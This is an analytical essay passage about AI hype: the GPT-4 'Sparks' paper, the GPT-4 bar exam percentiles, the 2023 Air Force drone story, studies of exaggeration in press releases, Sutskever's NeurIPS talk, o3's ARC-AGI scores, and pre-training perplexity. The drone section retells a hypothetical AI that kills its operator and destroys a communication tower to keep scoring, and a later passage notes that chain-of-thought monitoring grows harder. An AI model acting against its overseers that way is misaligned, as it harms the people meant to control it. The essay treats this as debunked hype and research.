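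In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured that inconsistency with systematic tests, which the Microsoft team had not run. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do best on common tasks and likely-looking answers, even where likelihood should not matter. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

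GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text, as well as on the task. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

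A person who understands a shift of 13 can also do a shift of 12, if slowly. These results are hard to reconcile with the "deep and flexible understanding" that Bubeck and his colleagues believed they had seen. But they fit well with Bubeck's other remarks that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad problems yet was liable to make primary-school mistakes, and that its intelligence was of a different type from a human's. McCoy and colleagues likewise concluded that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were people.

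Critics also suspected that the paper was an advertisement. Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science", and Sap saw it as an example of companies turning research papers into "PR pitches". Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, told The New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and had settled on "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. Their explanation partly supports the criticism, at least of the title. But the paper also discussed at length GPT-4's inability to plan, which a pure advertisement would be unlikely to do.

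### The bar exam score

OpenAI relied on the kind of human exam that Bubeck distrusted. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. That put it "in the top 10% of test takers", while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th percentile. The law professor Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues had run the test, and their study came out on 14 March as part of GPT-4's launch event, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*.

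A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out whom OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, and it matched a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it.

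Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed only the group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve around a mean of 287.6, which he derived from official data, and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate:

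σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. On the resulting curve, 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who pass, 31, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The article's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300 in one of its tables.

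The right comparison group depends on the question. Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates to see how it does against people who take the exam, and with those who passed to see how it does against lawyers. A group made up mostly of people who had failed before seems unlikely to suit any question about GPT-4.

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that Katz and his co-author Michael Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez first released it. They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection that February candidates are unusually weak.

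The multiple-choice half of GPT-4's score of 298 is solid, but the essay half is doubtful. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% compared with 75.7%, though the result depended on the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates. The essay graders were lawyers, but they did not report using the official marking guide or having any training in grading the exam, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

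Later studies have adopted the lower percentiles, including *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a 2025 paper on training language models for the exam. The full title of Live Science's article *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* adds that GPT-4 "didn't even break the 70th percentile". That is true of the whole exam but not of the multiple-choice part, and a reader could easily miss that GPT-4 had passed with 28 points to spare in most states that use the exam. The same method put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was very large even by the stricter count. The percentiles don't show whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor observed, does not consist of answering exam questions.

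### The paper after later models

In March 2023, Bubeck thought that AI would leave no room for doubt if it could prove theorems that humans could not. He considered this plausible, and wondered what people would make of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, if no human could understand it. In the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, and McCoy were still arguing over whether scaling up language models could produce the new techniques that such proofs need. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

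He was also right about planning. He had suggested that predicting the next word might be good enough for training a model, but that a system would have to produce its answers differently to plan and correct its mistakes. Since late 2024, leading models have worked through problems at length before answering, and can abandon an approach that fails.

The word "early" has held up better than critics expected. Marcus wrote in 2023 that he didn't think GPT-4 had much to do with AGI. That view is harder to defend now that GPT-4's successors have gone so much further. But his complaint about the evidence still holds, because Bubeck's team had striking examples from a model that outsiders couldn't examine, and no way to measure how far it was from AGI.

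The word "incomplete" also remained accurate for some time. Bubeck gave a lack of memory as one of his two reasons for not calling GPT-4 a full AGI, and in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories.

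## The 2023 drone talk and what studies of scientific meetings found

Critics of the GPT-4 paper could read all 155 pages of it, but people who hear about a conference talk often have only someone else's summary. A speaker's mistake can therefore spread widely before anyone asks him about it. This happened in 2023 to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. His talk was about the dangers of AI, not about when AGI would arrive, but claims about AGI can spread from talks to headlines in the same way. Reporters and fact-checkers recorded nearly every step in Hamilton's case.

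### From the talk to the headlines

Hamilton spoke at a summit on air and space combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the society's own report, reports just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, including some from the media.

Hamilton described a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites and learned by earning points for destroying them. A human operator had the final say on each strike, and the drone got no points when he refused one. Hamilton said that the drone therefore killed the operator, and that when its trainers began deducting points for this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

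Robinson and Bridgewater put this story under the heading "Is Skynet here already?" Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post by an aviation writer, explains that Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The heading was sensational, but the society's writers do not seem to have invented the test. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reprints the passage in which they quote Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". If they quoted him correctly, he presented the test as something the Air Force had done.

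The story began to spread widely about a week after the summit, when people shared the passage on Twitter without the rest of the report, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The programmer Simon Willison copied the passage to his blog on 1 June and later added a note that the story was only a thought experiment (Willison, 2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) describes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that retold the story in five short sentences and mentioned the simulation only in an attached screenshot.

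Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". At 8:37 that evening, its editors put quotation marks around "Kills" and stressed that nobody had died. They changed the article again at 12:55 a.m., after the Air Force denied running such a simulation, and at 7:30 a.m., when the society passed on a correction from Hamilton. He said he had misspoken and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, though he thought the outcome was plausible without running it. Full Fact could not find out who had devised the thought experiment.

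An Air Force spokesperson said that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. This is hard to reconcile with his own admission, and the longer passage makes the test sound more real than the tweets do. The correction also didn't reach everyone. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, a PolitiFact fact check (Tuquero, 2023), examined an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the correction, that still told the story as fact.

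### Where a check could have stopped it

The society's writers had the best chance to catch the error. Before publishing, they could have asked Hamilton when the test took place, who ran it and whether there was a written record. He would presumably have realised his mistake at once.

Reporters could also have stopped the story on 1 June. Vice and The War Zone asked Hamilton's test wing for comment but published before it replied. Air Force headquarters denied the story within hours, so a reporter who waited until the next morning would have had both the denial and Hamilton's correction. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida, so Hamilton's own statement mattered more.

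The story also had a logical gap that readers could have noticed on their own. If the drone needed an operator's approval to fire, killing him would have left it unable to strike, and if it could fire without approval, he was not really in control. The War Zone raised a version of this problem, asking whether the drone could rewrite its own rules. It also asked why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on their own side when they could have made such attacks impossible. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, the reporter describes spending several hours one morning talking to experts in defence and AI, all of whom were very sceptical.

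The timing may have made people less careful. Hamilton's story spread two days after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and Defense One mentioned that statement in its report on the Air Force's denial.

The correction removed the evidence for Hamilton's warning, but it doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Fear of Landing quotes a TechCrunch writer who doubted that the military would train drones so crudely but agreed that a system built to maximise a score can behave unpredictably. Hamilton's account was still hype, because he reported a test that had never happened.

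### Medical presentations that made the news

Researchers have analysed news about AI in general, but most of the evidence on how the press covers scientific meetings comes from medicine. In 2002 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin and their colleague Baczek published a study in JAMA, a leading medical journal. They found 252 news stories about 147 presentations at five prominent medical meetings held in 1998, then searched medical journals for the same work.

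Dartmouth Medical School's *Research Presentations at Scientific Meetings Often Receive Unwarranted Media Coverage* (2002) reported that after three to three and a half years, half of the presentations had appeared in high-impact journals, a quarter had appeared in low-impact ones, and a quarter were still unpublished. The 39 presentations that had made the front page of a newspaper had no better publication record than the rest. Woloshin told Dartmouth Medicine, in *Research may be exaggerated on its way to press*, that work with a press release was more likely to reach the front page but slightly less likely to reach a high-impact journal.

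A quarter is a low unpublished share for conference research. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* combines 425 reports that followed 307,028 biomedical presentations, and only 37% of those presentations led to a full publication. The comparison is rough, because the fields and follow-up periods differ, but it suggests that the work in the news was published more often than average. Unpublished work isn't necessarily wrong, but other scientists can't examine it properly, and newspaper readers can't tell whether the research they are reading about belongs to the unpublished quarter.

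Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Media reporting on research presented at scientific meetings*, examined whether journalists warned audiences about this. They collected 174 newspaper stories and 13 television and radio stories about presentations at five meetings in 2002 and 2003. Two physicians coded each story independently and agreed on nearly everything. About a third of the stories left out the size of the study, and 40% gave no figure for the main result. Of 24 stories about studies with fewer than 30 people, only five mentioned that small studies give imprecise results.

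Twelve stories mentioned a journal article that was about to appear. Of the other 175, two warned that the work was unpublished, might not have been through peer review or might change. One of the two explained that a drug company would need three more years to find out whether its vaccine prevented HIV infection. The vaccine turned out not to prevent it. Woloshin and Schwartz checked only whether stories included such facts, not whether the facts were correct, so their figures cannot show how many stories were false.

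Preliminary results can also turn out to be right. Kotwani (2007) recounts in *The Media Miss Key Points in Scientific Reporting* how doctors began to give far more women with breast cancer a class of drugs called taxanes after researchers presented a trial at a meeting in May 1998. American regulators did not approve one of these drugs, paclitaxel, for early breast cancer until October 1999, and a journal published the trial data only in 2003. Many scientists had been sceptical, but the women did benefit, although their doctors had taken a risk they could not properly assess in 1998.

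Readers of such stories often don't learn what happened later. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* reports that newspapers covered 13.1% of initial studies and 2.4% of later studies on the same questions.

### Exaggeration in press releases

University press releases, like news stories, can exaggerate research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a release might claim that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that wine drinkers get it more often.

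Each type of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of the releases, and news stories usually followed the releases. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that contained exaggeration.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
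|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Sumner and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds of exaggeration in the news were 81/19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release and 18/82, or about 0.2, after an accurate one. The odds were therefore about 20 times as high after an exaggerated release, but exaggeration in the news was only about four and a half times as common.

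The result for advice disappeared in the repeat study, but the other two held up well. The advice result may have disappeared because exaggerated advice is hard to define. Press officers sometimes add a sensible warning, such as not to eat too much chocolate, and the researchers' rules counted this as exaggeration when the paper had no such warning.

Neither study could prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since a tempting subject might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 312 releases from nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). For randomly chosen releases, they suggested claims that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. The offices could refuse, and many were already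 writing cautiously, so the groups ended up much alike. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had tried to align the release's claims and 52% when they had not. When they instead sorted the stories by what the release actually said, the figures were 60% for releases whose claims matched the evidence and 32% for the others, but that comparison was not randomized.

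Cautious wording doesn't seem to have reduced news coverage of the universities' and journals' releases. In the experiment, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. In the two British observational studies, exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage either, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

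### What carries over to AI conferences

The publication figures from medicine apply poorly to AI. A medical presentation often gives early notice of work that may later appear in a journal. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whose reviewers read the papers beforehand. Many AI researchers also put their papers online first. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and related fields, and nine described posting preprints as a community norm. Most computer science conference papers on the largest preprint server appeared there before their formal publication, according to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023).

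Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that 77% of computer science preprints on that server eventually pass peer review. The remaining 23% is close to the quarter that goes unpublished in medicine, but anyone can still read and criticise an unpublished preprint.

Outsiders can increasingly test the work as well. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, but this figure is much less certain because they did not repeat any experiments. They took their success rates from an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with code and data and five of 15 with data alone.

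Reporters still have to use this access. van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022), in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 80 articles from four South African news sites and concluded that journalists needed to handle preprints more carefully. Zhou and colleagues also list premature media coverage as a drawback of preprints.

The findings about press releases probably apply better to AI, because AI companies and universities also write announcements that busy reporters rely on. Companies also have a large presence at AI conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of papers on language technology have at least one author from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 10% of papers at top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 had funding from large technology companies.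 Medicine is fairly similar, since 20% of the presentations in the news stories Woloshin and Schwartz studied had identifiable industry funding. These figures all cover research results, though, and companies may well employ a larger share of the invited speakers, whom organisers choose for their reputation.

Invited talks are the part of AI conferences most like Hamilton's summit, because nobody reviews them beforehand. Loose language can hide when a speaker moves from what he measured to what he imagines. Hamilton said that his drone "started realising" that the operator was in its way, which sounds as if he had observed a machine's thoughts. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises language researchers to tell the public what they mean by words such as "reason" and "predict", or to choose plainer ones, and suggests that conferences offer media training.

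Better wording can't solve the whole problem, because the questions medical reporters should ask, such as those about sample size and control groups, don't apply to a prediction about AGI. When a speaker moves from past results to a forecast, as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever did at NeurIPS in December 2024, a reporter has to find out where the results end and what, if anything, connects them to the forecast.

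## The December 2024 talk on the end of pre-training and the o3 results a week later

Sutskever gave his talk in Vancouver on 13 December 2024, when he accepted an award for a machine translation paper he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google. He had since helped found OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. He spoke for about 15 minutes and spent roughly the first half looking back. He then said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" and that the field was obviously heading for superintelligence.

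Some people took the talk as a sign that progress was stalling. One week later, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which had done far better than any earlier language model on a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Some people then believed that o3 was AGI.

### Why the data might run out

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of data, mostly text from the internet. Developers then train the model further to turn it into something like ChatGPT. Sutskever's argument starts from a 2014 slide, according to a transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"). On the slide, he and his co-authors had concluded that a very large neural network trained on a very large data set was bound to succeed. OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 that way, and Sutskever credited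 this kind of pre-training with all the progress people could see in 2024.

But a larger network needs more data. Sutskever said that the best learning algorithms require as many data points as the network has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer with a hundred times as much computing power would want a network ten times as large and ten times as much text to train it on.

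Computing power keeps growing because of better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters. Sutskever said the supply of data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached "peak data". Without more data, developers eventually can no longer make good use of extra computing power in pre-training.

The argument is sound for the method it describes, but researchers can find algorithms that learn more from the same text, as people evidently do, and they can produce new data. Sutskever mentioned both possibilities. He also said that the existing data would take the field quite far, but he did not estimate how much usable text there was or how much of it companies had already used, so his listeners couldn't tell how close the limit was.

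He listed three ideas for what might come next, all of which other people were already working on. One was agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Another was synthetic data, which models generate, though he said that working out what the term should mean was a big challenge. The third was to use more computing power while a model answers. OpenAI's o1, released that September, did this by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

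Sutskever was confident that researchers would find something new to scale up, and gave an example from biology. On a graph of brain size against body size, most mammals fall along one line, but humans' extinct relatives fall along a line with a different slope, so evolution had found a different way to scale brains. The example makes a new kind of scaling in AI easier to imagine, but gives no reason to think that engineers will find one. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions the talk in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, while complaining about theorising that is "incredibly simplistic and fanciful".

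That criticism applies more to the last few minutes of Sutskever's talk than to his argument about data. He predicted systems that would act on their own "in a real way", reason, understand things from limited data, stop getting confused and be self-aware, though he said he was not saying how or when. He presented no measurement or argument connecting the models of 2024 to such systems, so this part of the talk was hype.

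### How the talk changed in the retelling

Reporters kept different parts of what Sutskever had said. Reuters's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) led with Sutskever's warning that systems become less predictable the more they reason. It usefully mentioned that some people disagreed about superintelligence, but left out Sutskever's remarks that the existing data would go quite far and that he was giving no date. The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change* included the remark about existing data.

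Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* noted that Sutskever had not said how or when such AI would arrive. But the same article described pre-training as "rapidly approaching a ceiling" and quoted him as saying of data that "now we've run out". In the transcript, he speaks of a peak instead. The difference matters because a country at peak oil has not run out of oil and is producing more than ever. Another headline, *The AI pre-training age will soon come to an end*, added "soon", which nothing in the talk supports.

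Some readers thought that AI had hit a wall, partly because of the talk. Sutskever had also told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, and leaks from several leading companies suggested the same, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The centre replied that pre-training is only one stage of building a model and that the later stages were still improving quickly. Sutskever had said something similar on stage.

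Other readers took the talk as a promise that superintelligence was coming. The video description, which CSDN reproduces with the transcript, combines the talk's two halves into the claim that pre-training will end and "what comes next is superintelligence". According to a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which CSDN also prints, Sutskever said that AI was "inevitably moving toward superintelligence". He actually closed by saying that the future was impossible to predict and that all kinds of things were possible. Both interpretations were easy to support because he sounded certain that pre-training would end and that superintelligence would arrive, but gave no date for either.

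### The two o3 scores

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December, the last of twelve days of announcements. The model set a record on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and achieved a striking result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

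The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a system gains little by memorising old answers. The organisers also keep two sets of 100 puzzles private so that the answers cannot end up in a model's training data, as Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* explains. GPT-3 scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The o1 models reached 32%. The best result before o3 was 53%, from a researcher who combined a language model with a program that evolved and tested many candidate solutions.

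Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, ran o3 on 100 of the hidden puzzles at two levels of computing power, which OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

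The second run used about 172 times as much computing power as the first and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. That is about seven and a half doublings of computing power, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. The costs are later estimates based on the price of a similar model. Willison (2024) noted on the day of the announcement that the cost of the larger run was undisclosed. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

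Only the 75.7% score qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit. Headline writers preferred the higher score. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* is an accurate title, but it omits that only the lower score met the rules and that the higher one cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI had also openly trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much of the improvement over GPT-4o came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with the format. The training alone seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the hidden puzzles had different rules.

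Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new problems, called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought o3 searched through many chains of reasoning, written in ordinary language, until it found one that described how to solve the puzzle, though he stressed that outsiders could only speculate. He also thought GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computing power. His account of o3 supported Sutskever's suggestion that companies could make progress by having models compute more while answering.

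But Sutskever deserves only limited credit for foresight here. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project produced the first convincing results on training models to reason. Sutskever was chief scientist then, so he was probably describing work he already knew well.

### Whether o3 was AGI

Some people on social media declared that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen also wrote on his blog that he seriously thought it was AGI. He invited readers to ask it many questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

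Chollet had rejected the idea on the day of the announcement. He wrote that passing his test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he did not think o3 was there yet. Even with the larger amount of computing power, o3 failed about 9% of the 400 public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward. He proposed a different sign of AGI, that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was also impressed by the leap in performance, but cautious because OpenAI had revealed so little about how o3 worked, according to *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. The article's headline also said that o3 was "still not AGI".

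Chollet was well placed to judge but not neutral, because his organisation was about to launch a harder test, which would have been less useful if o3 were already AGI. But his argument doesn't depend on who made it. On the ten-ability scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed, reasoning about unfamiliar problems makes up a tenth of the total, and coloured grids cover only part of that. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 would have been almost no evidence of whether o3 could remember last week's work. Cowen had used the model for a wide range of questions, which is a better basis for a claim about generality, but he had no agreed standard to compare the answers with.

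There was good evidence from the start that o3 was a large advance, but not that its December scores amounted to AGI. The people who designed the test pointed out this lack of evidence in the post where they announced the scores.

### From 3% to 95.8% on the harder test

Chollet also wrote that early data suggested o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. ARC Prize launched the test in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, and people with no training can solve the puzzles within two attempts. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its small reasoning model o3-mini both scored 0%. GPT-4.5 was an especially large pre-trained model, so neither making a network bigger nor training it to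 reason was enough by itself.

In May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 had scored 3%, so his forecast was right by a wide margin. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI has confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested in December. Even so, the 3% score counts against concluding from the earlier 87.5% that o3 could solve any simple puzzle that people could.

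Such models learned to handle new puzzles fairly soon, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from the 3% that they never would. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions of the test at a negligible cost per puzzle, and he recalls how hard the second version had seemed a year and a half before. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a November 2026 result from ARC Prize in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, about what Chollet had expected of a smart person.

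Developers had more than a year to train on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so part of the gain may again come from practice. Chollet has not had to change his position on what the scores mean. In 2026, ARC Prize repeated that a near-perfect score on its third test, ARC-AGI-3, would not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the ability that o3 showed at enormous expense in December 2024 has since become cheap and reliable, as people who were excited about it then had expected.

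### What happened to pre-training

For almost two years, outsiders had little direct evidence about Sutskever's other claim because they saw only finished products, which can improve through better pre-training, later training, or more computing while they answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, isolated the effect of pre-training by reporting how well the company's models predict text after pre-training alone.

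The measure is log-perplexity. Researchers take data that they kept out of the training, in this case OpenAI's own program code, and let the model predict it one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, they note the probability p that the model had given to the token that actually came next, and then they average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

A model that predicted everything with certainty would score 0, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that OpenAI used on open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these figures mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (The typical value here is the geometric mean.)

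The pace of these gains varied widely. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was much larger. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki describes the acceleration in 2026 as steep. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to help from AI systems.

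Sutskever was therefore right about the situation in December 2024. Pre-training at OpenAI had nearly stopped producing better models, and the company's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning. This doesn't show that a shortage of data was the cause. OpenAI may also have preferred smaller models that were cheaper to run, or put its best people on reasoning, and either choice would have produced much the same graph.

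People who had predicted that AI as a whole would stop improving were wrong, even though pre-training had stalled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Perplexity could not have shown it because, as Pachocki explains, reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its prediction of the next token.

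Sutskever's prediction that pre-training would "unquestionably" end now looks overconfident. Two years after the talk, companies still pre-train their models, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 flagship, credits the model partly to "big bets across pre-training." The stock of human text cannot have grown nearly fast enough in two years to account for that, so developers evidently found ways to get more out of the data they had or to add to it. Sutskever could reply that he predicted only the end of pre-training "as we know it," and that pre-training in 2026 is different. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Pachocki does not say how much of the new models' training data is synthetic, and Sutskever never explained how much pre-training would have to change to count as a new kind.

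According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and it has admitted that it used little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Microsoft, which had permission to use the same data and divides text in the same way, measured 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6. This result makes the scale more useful for comparing companies, but it can't rule out a flaw in the older measurements.

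Another OpenAI study from the same month makes Sutskever's distinction between pre-training and reasoning less clear. He had compared pre-trained networks to human intuition, which takes a fraction of a second, and treated reasoning as something that developers would add. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training are also better at solving problems without writing out any steps, so better pre-training can replace some of the reasoning that models previously had to write out.

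Wang and colleagues expect this to make future models harder to oversee, because people now rely on reading a model's written reasoning to notice when something is wrong. This problem is different from the unpredictability Sutskever warned about, because a model's reasoning could be hidden even if its behavior were easy to predict. Sutskever was thinking of chess programs, whose moves surprise even the best human players because the programs calculate further ahead.

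Parts of Sutskever's description of superintelligence have begun to come true. He said that the systems of 2024 were only very slightly agentic, and models now carry out long tasks on their own. But he gave no date, so the prediction can't be proven wrong, and he didn't say what would make a system agentic "in a real way". There is also no accepted test for whether a machine is aware of itself.

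## Mathematics announcements, from a closed meeting in 2025 to the proofs of 2026

Claims about mathematics are much easier to test than predictions of self-aware machines. A calculation has a right answer, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in enough detail. AI companies made many announcements about mathematics between December 2024 and November 2026, and outsiders could check most of them. The mathematics was correct in most of the disputes that followed.

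### FrontierMath and o3's 25%

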